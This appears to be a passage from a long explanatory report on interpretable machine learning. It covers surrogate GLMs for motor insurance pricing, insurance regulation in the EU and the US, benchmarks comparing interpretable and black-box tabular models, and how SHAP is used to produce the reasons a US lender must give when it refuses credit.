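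*Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022) sets out a car-insurance example in which a driver can follow the whole calculation for one price. It also uses the GLM to test post-hoc explanation methods. Since the GLM's coefficients show how it actually works, a method that works properly should lead to the same conclusions as they do.

### Using boosted trees to choose the cells

Someone has to choose the boundaries of the tariff's cells, and poor choices make it less accurate. Boosted trees find cut-offs and combinations of inputs automatically, and according to *Tab-TRM* (2026), they have become the de facto benchmark for predictive performance on insurance data. Henckaerts and colleagues designed maidrr, which uses a black-box model to choose the cells and then replaces that model with a generalized linear model (GLM).

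The procedure starts by training the black box. Henckaerts and colleagues used between 474 and 3,216 trees, depending on the portfolio. The software then measures each input's average effect, known as its partial dependence. To find the effect of a driver's being 20, it sets everyone's age to 20, leaves their other facts alone, runs the black box on all of them and averages the predictions. It repeats this for every age. In symbols, the effect of value x of input j is

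f̄ⱼ(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, the other inputs of driver i)

where the sum runs over all n drivers.

Next, the software puts values with similar effects into the same group. For inputs with a natural order, such as age, it can join only neighbouring values. For others, such as make of car, it can join any of them, and in one case it reduced 41 makes to 11 groups. It chooses the number of groups k that minimises

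Σ w(z − z̃)² + λ log₁₀(k)

Here z is the effect of one value, z̃ is the average effect of its group, w is the share of drivers with that value, and λ is the penalty for having more groups.

Suppose there are four ages, each with a quarter of the drivers, and their average effects are 0.20, 0.19, 0.10 and 0.10. Putting all four in one group gives an error of about 0.0023. Splitting them into two pairs reduces the error to almost nothing, and three groups remove it entirely. If λ is 0.001, the penalty is 0.0003 for two groups and 0.0005 for three, so two groups give the lowest total of error and penalty. If λ is 0.01, the penalty for two groups rises to 0.003, which is more than the reduction in error, so all the ages go into one group and age drops out of the tariff. In a Belgian portfolio, the procedure removed sex in this way, though nobody had specified that it should be excluded.

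The software handles pairs of inputs in a similar way. It selects the pairs that interact most strongly in the black box, subtracts the effects each input has alone, and groups what remains. This step produced the 0.92 correction in the Norwegian table.

Finally, the software fits a GLM to the groups, using the drivers' actual claims rather than the black box's predictions. It also uses actual claims to choose λ. This makes the GLM an unusual surrogate model, since it takes its cells from the black box but not its prices.

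### How close the copy comes

Accuracy and AUC don't suit a model that predicts a number of claims, so Henckaerts and colleagues used the Poisson deviance:

D = (2/n) Σ [y ln(y/f) − (y − f)]

where y is a driver's actual number of claims and f is the prediction. Lower is better. For a prediction of 0.09, a driver who makes no claim adds 0.18 to the sum (after doubling), and one who makes a single claim adds about 3.0.

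They applied the procedure to six public portfolios of motor liability insurance. The table shows how much higher the GLM's deviance was than the boosted trees', and what share of the variation in the trees' predictions the GLM reproduced (R²).

| Portfolio | Policyholders | Inputs | Increase in deviance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 67,856 | 5 | 0.10% | 0.86 |
| Belgium | 163,210 | 10 | 0.49% | 0.94 |
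| France, first portfolio | 137,254 | 9 | 1.80% | 0.91 |
| France, second portfolio | 677,925 | 8 | 0.92% | 0.78 |
| Norway | 183,999 | 4 | 0.03% | 0.99 |
| Pricing competition | 99,859 | 19 | 0.48% | 0.93 |
| Average | | | 0.64% | 0.90 |

Henckaerts and colleagues also trained two ordinary surrogates to imitate the trees' predictions directly. A decision tree with a maximum depth of four had an average loss of 1.97%, and a linear model had an average loss of 4.79%. Careful grouping therefore avoided most of the loss from these cruder surrogates.

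The losses may still understate the difference between the models. Most drivers make no claim in a given year (95% of them in the Norwegian portfolio), and no model can predict exactly who will. Much of the deviance is therefore noise that every model shares, which makes percentage differences look small. But the study's main text doesn't describe testing the models on a separate set of drivers. If the figures come from the training data, overfitting could have made the boosted trees look more accurate than they are, and the GLM's real loss could be smaller.

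*Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) uses the same idea with a neural network as the black box. It suggests that insurers could use the resulting GLM to learn from their data while keeping an explainable model.

### What a surrogate can establish

A close match on average can hide large differences for individual drivers. Henckaerts and colleagues made up three Belgian drivers and compared the two models' predictions for them.

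| Driver | Boosted trees | GLM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 0.285 | 0.386 | +36% |
| Medium risk | 0.140 | 0.123 | −12% |
| Low risk | 0.050 | 0.041 | −18% |

The high-risk driver is young, lives in Brussels, has a poor claims record and drives a new, powerful diesel car. At €2,000 a claim, the models' prices for this driver differ by about €200 a year. The reasons for the high risk were much the same in the boosted trees' feature attributions as in the GLM's multipliers, so comparing them would not have revealed the price gap.

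Whether the gap matters to the driver depends on which model sets the price. If the insurer uses the GLM, the table of multipliers shows how the price is actually calculated. Living in Brussels adds almost 50% to the price, and the driver, an actuary or a regulator can check and dispute that figure. The insurer can also change it by hand. The GLM might still be inaccurate or unfair, but everyone can see what it does, and the insurer can test its predictions against later claims.

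If the boosted trees still set the price, the same table describes a different price from the one drivers pay. A driver could conclude from it that a change would save money when the real price would hardly move. An R² of 0.94 doesn't show which drivers the table gets wrong. The insurer could find them by comparing the two models' prices for each customer, but customers can't do this without access to both models.

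Partial dependence can also mislead by averaging over combinations of facts that never occur together, such as an age of 18 and a discount for ten years without a claim. The black box's prediction for such a driver has no data to support it. Henckaerts and colleagues checked for this problem in several correlated vehicle inputs and found that another method, which handles correlation better, gave similar effects. Such errors do limited damage in their procedure because they can only produce poorly chosen groups, and the GLM then estimates each group's price from real claims. When partial dependence is itself the explanation, no later step corrects the errors.

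### Models that are readable from the start

An insurer can also build a readable model without first fitting a black box. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) presents the Actuarial Neural Additive Model, an additive model in which a small neural network learns the curve for each input or pair of inputs. A penalty during training keeps the curves smooth. A driver's position on the bonus-malus scale rises with past claims, and a higher position must never lower the predicted claim frequency. To enforce this rule, the software moves that curve to the nearest one that obeys it after each training step.

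To keep the model short, Laub and colleagues first trained ten versions with different random starting points and dropped the inputs whose curves were almost flat. They tested the method on artificial data with ten inputs, two of which were pure noise, and it discarded exactly those two. However, the smoothing also removed some real bends from one of the curves.

On the Belgian portfolio, the final model had seven curves and five heatmaps. The table shows how well it and the other models predicted the number of claims by drivers in a separate test set, measured by negative log-likelihood. Like the deviance, this is lower for better predictions.

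| Model | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Actuarial Neural Additive Model | 0.3788 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.3795 |
| LocalGLMnet | 0.3797 |
| Boosted trees | 0.3798 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.3801 |
| GLM | 0.3803 |
| Additive model with spline curves | 0.3840 |

The readable model ranked first, but it beat the GLM by only 0.4%, and the results come from a single split of the data. They are better evidence that the black boxes had no clear advantage here than that the readable model is superior.

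LocalGLMnet calculates a price from coefficients, as a GLM does, but a neural network sets those coefficients separately for each driver. The resulting table of multipliers explains the driver's current price. It doesn't reliably show how the price would change if the driver bought a less powerful car, because the network might then change the coefficients for age and region as well. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* examines one randomly chosen case and finds that LocalGLMnet and boosted trees both combined up to eight inputs. Ignoring these combinations could give a false ranking of LocalGLMnet's three most important inputs.

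The same study compares models of claim severity for accidental-damage cover, using private data for 2012 to 2021 from the French firm ADDACTIS, where two of the three authors work. An Explainable Boosting Machine with pairwise interactions had the lowest deviance on test data, at 0.7318. Two kinds of boosted trees came next, including XGBoost at 0.7332. A GLM with groups taken from a simpler Explainable Boosting Machine scored 0.7364.

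The GLM's deviance was thus only 0.6% higher than the winner's. But predicting the same average cost for every claim would score 0.8029, and the best model improved on that by only 0.0711. The GLM fell short of the best model by 0.0046, or about 6% of that improvement. By this measure, using a simple table causes a small but real loss of accuracy, which an additive model with pairwise terms avoided.

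A neural additive model, closely related to the model that performed best on the Belgian data, ranked last on these data. It was also the only model to fail a test of calibration that matters particularly in insurance. Customers with a predicted cost of €500 should cost €500 on average. Otherwise some customers are subsidising others.

### A disputed price adjustment in Maryland

Even a fully readable risk model doesn't make the final price readable if the insurer adjusts that price afterwards. Allstate, a large American insurer, asked Maryland's regulator to approve new car-insurance rates and a formula for moving existing customers towards them. The regulator rejected the plan as discriminatory.

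In 2020, The Markup, an American news site, and Consumer Reports analysed customer data from Allstate's filing. They found that the formula would have allowed increases of up to 20% for customers who already paid the most, while capping other customers' increases at about 5%. The pattern was simple to see in the data, but a customer could not have seen it from a renewal notice alone. A table of risk multipliers would not have revealed it either, because the adjustment was applied after the risk calculation.

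### What supervisors ask insurers to explain

The *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), sets out how national supervisors in the EU should apply existing insurance law to AI, without adding new requirements. It covers motor insurance because the EU's AI Act treats pricing as high-risk only in life and health insurance.

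EIOPA expects insurers to ensure that people can get a meaningful explanation of an AI system's outcomes, in proportion to the risk. To meet this expectation, an insurer can choose an explainable algorithm, or use a complex one only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model, which is essentially what maidrr does. It can also apply post-hoc methods to a black box if it documents and addresses the methods' limitations. If a full explanation is impossible and no suitable alternative exists, EIOPA suggests stronger safeguards and more human oversight.

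Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a comprehensive account of how the system works, while customers who ask should learn, in simple language, how it influenced a decision that materially affects them. A GLM's table could serve both purposes. A feature attribution for one price might satisfy the customer but would not show the supervisor how the whole system works.

EIOPA also asks insurers to make reasonable efforts to remove unlawful proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a forbidden one. It cites European Commission guidance on a court ruling about sex and insurance. Under that guidance, insurers may charge more for a larger engine even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but they may not use a driver's height or weight. A reader can spot height in a table of multipliers, but would also need data on the customers to find out whether region acts as a proxy for ethnicity.

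In the United States, states regulate insurance. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended rules for life insurers to car and health insurers from October 2025. The rules apply to companies that use outside data about consumers, such as credit scores, shopping habits or driving records collected from their cars or phones, and to models built on such data. Car insurers had to file their first full compliance reports by July 2026. After an adverse decision, the insurer must give people the information they need "to take meaningful action". This comes close to requiring recourse, but the regulation doesn't specify what the information must include. In the Norwegian tariff, it would be more useful to tell a driver about the distance limit than about the region.

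New York's Department of Financial Services told insurers in a 2024 circular letter on underwriting and pricing to give specific reasons for an adverse decision. It said they could not justify a vague answer by pointing to a vendor's proprietary algorithm, so the kind of secrecy that protected the COMPAS formula would not excuse one.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state regulators, has moved more slowly towards binding rules. Its 2023 bulletin on AI is guidance, not a model law, as InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* points out. Papers for a December 2025 meeting (NAIC, 2025) record a disagreement about whether to go further. Peter Kochenburger, a consumer representative, worried about delays to consumers' right to review and correct the information insurers use. David Snyder, representing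 an insurers' trade association, said the industry saw no need for a model law.

Regulators in 12 states began testing a set of questions for insurers in March 2026, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, advises insurers to list their AI systems, with each one's inputs and outputs and whether it affects prices, eligibility or adverse decisions. Regulators can use such a list to choose which systems to examine, but it doesn't show customers how their prices were set.

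At a February 2026 meeting, a participant asked why the drafters had removed the definition of a generalized linear model (GLM) from the questions, according to NAIC (2026) minutes. Whether a GLM counts as AI is also uncertain in Europe, because the Commission's guidelines place some uses of linear and logistic regression outside the legal definition. EIOPA notes that insurers must manage the risks of their mathematical models whether or not they count as AI, so switching from boosted trees to a GLM would not free an insurer from supervision.

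## Sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets: is there a general accuracy cost?

In the recidivism, credit and insurance studies, the best readable model sometimes matched the best black box and sometimes fell slightly behind. Each study covers a few datasets at most, so none can show which result is typical. Benchmarks that test the same methods on many datasets give better evidence.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is probably the largest benchmark of interpretable models so far. The researchers started with a public collection of 450 datasets. They removed artificial and outdated datasets, those with too many missing values, and classification tasks with more than two classes. This left 79 datasets for classification and 137 for regression, which means predicting a number, such as a price.

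The study tested seven methods on classification and nine on regression. Decision trees, nearest neighbours, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) and a neural additive model called IGANN appear in both groups, so the total of sixteen counts them twice. Nearest neighbours classifies a case by looking up the most similar past cases. The others include several linear models, a search for provably optimal small trees (GOSDT), and symbolic regression, which looks for a short formula that fits the data.

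For each dataset, the researchers trained every method on half of the cases, used a quarter to choose its settings and tested it on the remaining quarter. They did this four times with different splits. The depth limit for trees was six.

Their main measure for classification was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) with recall (the share of positive cases that the model flags):

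F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 80 borrowers default and a model flags 100 people, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 score is 0.67. For regression, the study used R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains.

### Results within the interpretable group

In classification, the EBM did slightly better than the other methods, while naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did clearly worse. The remaining five were too close to rank. The researchers also tried to predict which method would win from a dataset's properties, such as its size and how much the classes overlap. This mostly failed for classification, so someone building a credit model has to train several methods and compare them.

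Regression produced a clear ranking, with the EBM first, followed by symbolic regression, IGANN and polynomial regression, and then ordinary linear models, trees and nearest neighbours. In direct comparisons, the EBM's lead over symbolic regression, which produces a single formula, was not statistically significant. Symbolic regression did relatively worse on larger datasets, however, and tripling its time limit on ten of them made almost no difference. The researchers attribute this weakness to the penalty for long formulas, which kept the formulas short when the data could have supported longer, more accurate ones.

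The researchers then made the test cases differ from the training cases. For classification, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two. For regression, they left a quarter of the range of outcomes out of the training data and tested on that quarter, as if a house-price model had been trained without expensive houses. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still performed best in regression, while trees and polynomial regression fell behind. A tree predicts the average of the training cases in a leaf, so it can't predict a price above the highest in its training data. The classification methods were still hard to tell apart. These tests are milder than moving a risk tool from Kentucky to Florida, which can also change how the inputs relate to the outcome.

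Small models took longer to train. GOSDT needed about a hundred times as long as ordinary, greedy decision trees, but its trees were much smaller and predicted almost as well. The researchers call this extra time an "interpretability tax". The final training of each model had a limit of five minutes on one processor core, so the extra time would hardly matter to a lender that retrains its model once a month.

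### Adding black boxes to the comparison

The benchmark doesn't include boosted trees or any other black box, so it can rank interpretable methods but can't show how their accuracy compares with a black box's. It cites a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but that study concentrates on additive models.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public leaderboard that includes both kinds of model. The team checked 1,053 datasets from earlier research by hand and kept 51. Several concern loans or bankruptcy, and one is the FICO home-equity data. They tuned each method with up to 200 combinations of settings and took the EBM's range of settings from its developers. The 216-dataset benchmark had restricted the EBM to 200 rounds of training and two pairs of inputs, so TabArena is a fairer test of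 it.

TabArena rates methods with Elo scores, as in chess. A method that leads another by D points should beat it with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

which is 91% for a lead of 400. A second measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over all datasets. For tasks with two classes, the error is 1 − AUC.

The table shows the leaderboard in autumn 2026, which Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *TabAbax*, a report on their own model. The leaderboard covers 38 classification and 13 regression datasets. Every entry except the pretrained models is tuned and combines several fitted versions of its method. LightGBM, like XGBoost, is a program for training boosted trees.

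| Model | Elo, classification | Improvability | Elo, regression | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,920 | 5.7% | 2,395 | 0.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,845 | 9.2% | 2,144 | 2.8% |
| LightGBM | 1,416 | 19.3% | 1,515 | 10.6% |
| XGBoost | 1,365 | 20.1% | 1,444 | 11.1% |
| EBM | 1,302 | 22.1% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| Linear | 1,070 | 32.1% | 435 | 38.7% |

In classification, LightGBM should beat the EBM about two times out of three. The EBM's margin of error overlaps with XGBoost's but not with LightGBM's. On a dataset where the best model has an AUC of 0.80, average improvability would put LightGBM at about 0.752 and the EBM at 0.743. This gap of 0.009 is close to the one between the EBM and XGBoost in the Kentucky recidivism data. The conversion is rough because easy datasets can dominate the average. On those, cutting the error from 0.002 to 0.001 counts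 as a 50% improvement, though few users would notice it.

The EBM does worse in regression. It was the best interpretable method for regression in the 216-dataset benchmark, but LightGBM, a black-box model, should still beat it 89% of the time.

The EBM entry is also a little harder to read than a single EBM, because an average of several additive models is itself additive only if it averages log-odds, not probabilities.

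### Pretrained models

Until recently, boosted trees were the usual black-box standard for comparison on tables of data. Pretrained tabular models now perform best. These are neural networks trained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Such a model takes a lender's past cases and a new application as input and makes a prediction without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million parameters. Its decision boundary depends on those parameters and on every past case the lender supplies, so it is even harder to describe than that of boosted trees.

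Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM in classification 97% of the time. On the same imaginary dataset with a best AUC of 0.80, it would score about 0.788, which is 0.045 above the EBM. The EBM's average improvability over all 51 datasets rose from 14.4% in the first leaderboard, in 2025, to 20.6% in autumn 2026, mainly because newer models had lowered the best errors. Studies that found no accuracy cost by comparing readable models with boosted trees therefore need repeating with pretrained models.

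TabArena also favours black boxes in one respect. Erickson and colleagues kept only datasets for which a random split into training and test cases makes sense, but a lender always uses its model on people who apply after those in the training data. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets, includes tests on later cases and on groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs reports that tuned neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on these two kinds of data and on very large datasets, although TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them when the datasets have at most 100,000 rows.

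BeyondArena includes linear models but not the EBM. According to the ratings Cheng and colleagues list, LightGBM should beat a linear model in classification 75% of the time on BeyondArena and 88% on TabArena. Black boxes may therefore have a smaller advantage in realistic conditions, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as how many datasets contain text.

### Small differences and chance

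A tie on one dataset may only mean that the test set was small. If a model classifies 67% of 1,000 test cases correctly, the standard error of that figure is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 70%. If someone tests a second model on a different 1,000 cases, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points. The models would have to differ by about 4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

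Testing both models on the same cases is more precise, because cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that only the first model is right in 50 of the 1,000 cases, and only the second in 30. The first is then 2 points more accurate, with a standard error of about √(50 + 30) / 1,000, or 0.9 points, so the lead is probably real. If the counts were instead 160 and 140, the lead would still be 2 points, but the standard error would be 1.7 points and chance could easily explain the lead. Readers can't calculate this standard error from studies that report only each model's accuracy, because they also need the number of cases in which exactly one model was right.

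Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the models are equally good. With 100,000 test cases, the standard error for one model falls to 0.15 points, so a gap of one point, or 1,000 more wrong decisions, is easy to detect. Gaps too small to be significant on any one dataset can also be evidence of a difference if they consistently favor the same method. If two methods were equally good, the chance of one of them winning on at least 30 of 38 datasets would be less than one in a thousand.

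### Why so many models tie

Some ties remain with plenty of data. The usual explanation starts from the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. It contains every model that predicts almost as well as the best one:

{f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

Here L(f) is the error of model f on the data, f* is the best model of the type being considered, and θ is the extra error that the user will accept. If the best model is wrong 33% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 34% of the time.

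Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. They assume that every complex model has a simple one within distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' predictions differ. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain all the models within δ of some model, at least one must be simple. In the same way, if every point in a city is within 100 metres of a fire hydrant, any park that contains a circle with a radius of 100 metres contains a hydrant.

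The argument fails if the simple models are too far apart. Three-rule lists can't approximate every boundary that a thousand trees can draw, particularly when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. The argument can also fail if the set of accurate models is small because only one complicated pattern explains the outcome. A model that is simple in the mathematical sense only has to belong to a more restricted class, which could include a linear model with 500 inputs, so people may not be able to read it. The argument also shows only that a simple model exists, and finding it may require a long search like GOSDT's.

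Measuring the Rashomon set directly is usually impractical, so *Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends a rule of thumb from the same research. If many different kinds of model perform about equally well when trained on the data, the set is probably large. By this test, the 79 classification datasets look promising for simple models, although the benchmark compared only interpretable methods. The TabArena results are less encouraging. Where a pretrained model clearly beats the EBM, the EBM is outside the Rashomon set for any small θ, at least if the set covers both kinds of model.

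### How noise helps simple models

Noise, the part of an outcome that the inputs can't predict, makes models look more alike in accuracy. Suppose one model draws the true boundary and another gets it wrong for 10% of cases. Without noise, they are 100% and 90% accurate. If chance then reverses 30% of the outcomes, the first model is 70% accurate and the second is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% accurate, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4. If chance reverses a share p of outcomes everywhere, every such gap is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so more models fit within the same θ. This may be one reason so many models tie at predicting reoffending.

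*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) makes a different argument, based on how the analyst responds to noise. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of data to another. Flexible models then tend to fit the noise and do badly on new cases. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models (the Rashomon ratio) is nearly as good as the best one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that the analyst has reason to simplify even when a complex process produced the data.

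The 2023 paper proves part of this for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. Adding random noise with variance σ² to every input raises the expected squared error of a model with weights w by σ²(w₁² + w₂² + …). The noise therefore acts as an extra penalty on large weights, which restricts the models and raises the Rashomon ratio.

A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more good models, since the analyst has also reduced the total number of models. The argument is also weaker for large datasets. With enough cases, random errors average out, flexible models stop fitting them, and the analyst has less reason to simplify.

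In the 216-dataset benchmark, noise in the regression datasets hurt most methods about equally. If noise favoured simple methods, linear models should have caught up on the noisiest datasets. The result is only weak evidence against that idea, because the measure of noise was the error from predicting each case from its nearest neighbour, which is also high when the data are sparse.

### Neural networks built to be interpretable

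Some researchers try to avoid the trade-off by making a flexible model readable. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) takes this approach with a neural network. It starts with an ordinary trained network, whose last hidden layer turns each case into a list of numbers h, most of which mix several patterns. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites h as a longer list of features, a = ReLU(Mh + b), and training pushes most of the features to zero. The final score is a weighted sum of these features.

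The software interprets each feature by looking for a short rule that describes the training cases that activate it most strongly. In an income dataset, for example, one feature has the rule "not married, aged 37 or under, and below a certain level of education". The table shows the average F1 score across classes and the number of features that contribute to a typical decision.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost | Active features |
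|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 | 29 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 33 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 19 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 3 |
| Forest types | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 115 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 32 |
| Cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 27 |

XNNTab beats the two readable models on most of these datasets and comes close to XGBoost on several. On the credit data, it only ties with logistic regression, and 1,000 cases are too few to read much into the differences between the top three models. The comparison also leaves out additive models such as the EBM, which are stronger competitors. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports accuracies on the income data of 85.1% for a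 plain decision tree and 85.0% for XNNTab.

It is also doubtful whether XNNTab is interpretable. A person can read the weights, but the neural network still calculates the features, and the rules only approximate them. The rule about unmarried people aged 37 or under covers 61% of the cases that strongly activate its feature, and another rule covers just 24%. For some features the software finds no rule at all, although the model still uses them. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that rule extraction is post hoc and not always complete. A clerk could calculate an applicant's score from a scorecard, but not from the full list of XNNTab's rules.

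### Is the trade-off a myth?

Researchers still disagree about whether interpretability reduces accuracy. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) summarise both sides in *Improving Explanations*. Some researchers hold that simpler models are less accurate. Others accept this in theory but say that it rarely happens in practice, and that nobody has an objective measure of interpretability to test it with.

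Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different models. As in the credit studies, the size of the gap depends on the choice of interpretable model, but it depends just as much on the choice of black box. In TabArena's classification tasks, the EBM is close to boosted trees and well behind the best pretrained models, so the claim that the trade-off is a myth was more plausible when boosted trees were the strongest competitor. Even when the average loss in accuracy is small, some datasets show no loss and others a large one. The classification results in the 216-dataset benchmark suggest that nobody can reliably tell in advance which kind they have.

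Defenders of interpretable models can reply that these benchmarks use fixed data. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that better inputs could change the ranking. Readable models may help people improve the data, as in Rudin's work on the New York power grid, but neither benchmark tests this. A proper test would give teams the same raw records and let them correct the data, with some teams using readable models and others using black boxes.

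## US credit refusals: turning a complex score into stated reasons

A US lender may use a model that nobody can interpret, but it must be able to tell applicants why it refused them credit. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) notes that the duty also covers decisions made with AI.

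### What the lender has to state

Under Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

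Under the official interpretations, a commentary that accompanies the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender can't leave out a principal factor just because the applicant would find it odd. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, or say what would reverse the decision. It can give "length of residence" as a reason, for example, even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. For the refused applicant with a 34% debt ratio and one missed payment, the regulation's sample form offers two suitable phrases without numbers, one about delinquent credit obligations and one about excessive obligations in relation to income.

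The Senate committee that reported on this duty in 1976 expected it to discourage discrimination, because lenders would know they had to explain their refusals. The committee also hoped that refused applicants would learn where their credit was weak and get a chance to correct mistakes in their records.

With a scorecard, a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by looking for the inputs on which the applicant lost the most points. Boosted trees have no table of points, so lenders that use them often rely on SHAP, a feature attribution method that assigns points to the inputs after the model has made its prediction.

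### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants when each one's contribution depends on who else takes part. Participants join one at a time, and each one's share is the average amount they add on arrival, taken over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee applied this to predictions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The participants become the model's inputs, and the proceeds become the difference between one person's score and the average score of a comparison group.

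The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i. v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the comparison group. The second bracket is the change in that average when input i also takes the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

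When inputs interact, the order in which they are changed matters. Suppose the fictional lender's model added an extra 0.6 to the log-odds of anyone with both a debt ratio above 30% and a missed payment. We can compare the refused applicant with someone who has a ratio of 30%, a clean record and log-odds of −1.5. If the debt ratio is changed first, it adds 0.2, and the missed payment then adds 1.4 (0.8 plus the extra 0.6). If the missed payment is changed first, it adds 0.8, and the debt ratio then adds 0.8 (0.2 plus the extra 0.6). Averaging the two orders splits the extra 0.6 equally, giving 0.5 for debt and 1.1 for the missed payment.

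Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing the total that meets four conditions. The contributions must add up to the whole difference. An input that never changes the score must get nothing, and two inputs that always have the same effect must get the same amount. If a score is the sum of two models' scores, each input's contribution must be the sum of its contributions in the two models. The last condition lets software handle boosted trees by calculating contributions for one tree at a time and adding them up.

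These conditions make SHAP less arbitrary than many other ways of dividing a score. But none of them involves the threshold, so a large contribution may have little to do with which side of the boundary someone is on.

### The refused applicant's reasons

The original loan model has no interactions, so the order of arrival makes no difference. An input's Shapley value is simply its weight multiplied by the gap between the applicant's value and the comparison group's average. Suppose the average applicant has a ratio of 30% and 0.5 missed payments. Then

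debt: 0.05 × (34 − 30) = +0.2

missed payments: 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.4

The average log-odds are −1.1 and the refused applicant's are −0.5. The contributions from missed payments and debt add up to the difference of 0.6. Missed payments contribute twice as much as debt, so the lender would list them first.

The choice of comparison group can reverse this order. The official interpretations accept several methods of selecting reasons from a credit score and describe two. A lender can compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, as above, or with the average of those who scored at or just above the passing mark. In the fictional model, applicants with no missed payments just pass at a ratio of about 32%, and those with one missed payment just pass at about 16%. If these two groups are equal in size, applicants who just pass have an average ratio of 24% and an average of 0.5 missed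 payments.

| Comparison group | Average debt ratio | Average missed payments | Contribution of debt | Contribution of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 30% | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Applicants who just passed | 24% | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Debt now comes first. The model, the applicant and the decision are the same in both rows, and the lender could defend either ranking. The lender can list both inputs here, but with 50 inputs and room for four reasons, the choice of comparison group could determine which ones the applicant hears about.

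The order of the reasons also gives the applicant little guidance on how to get the loan. Erasing the missed payment would still leave a predicted risk of 21% and another refusal. Cutting the debt ratio to 16% would reverse the decision, even though debt comes second in the first ranking. "Missed payments" accurately explains why the score was worse than average, but it would mislead an applicant who took it as advice on getting approved.

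One problem is that the lender would also refuse the average applicant, whose predicted risk in this example is 25%. The contributions of 0.2 and 0.4 therefore measure the distance between two points on the same side of the boundary. The second comparison is better in this respect because its contributions total 0.9, about how far the applicant is from passing. But it can't show which of the two inputs the applicant can change.

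### Attributions for complex models

The calculation is harder for real credit models than for a model with two inputs. The 23 inputs in the FICO data form about 8.4 million sets, and an exact calculation would need the average score for each one. Software usually estimates the answer from a sample of sets or uses a shortcut that works for tree-based models.

Someone also has to decide what it means to leave an input out. One version of SHAP replaces the missing input with values from other applicants, whether or not those values fit the applicant's other details. Its results can then depend on predictions for people who couldn't exist, as with partial dependence in the motor insurance study.

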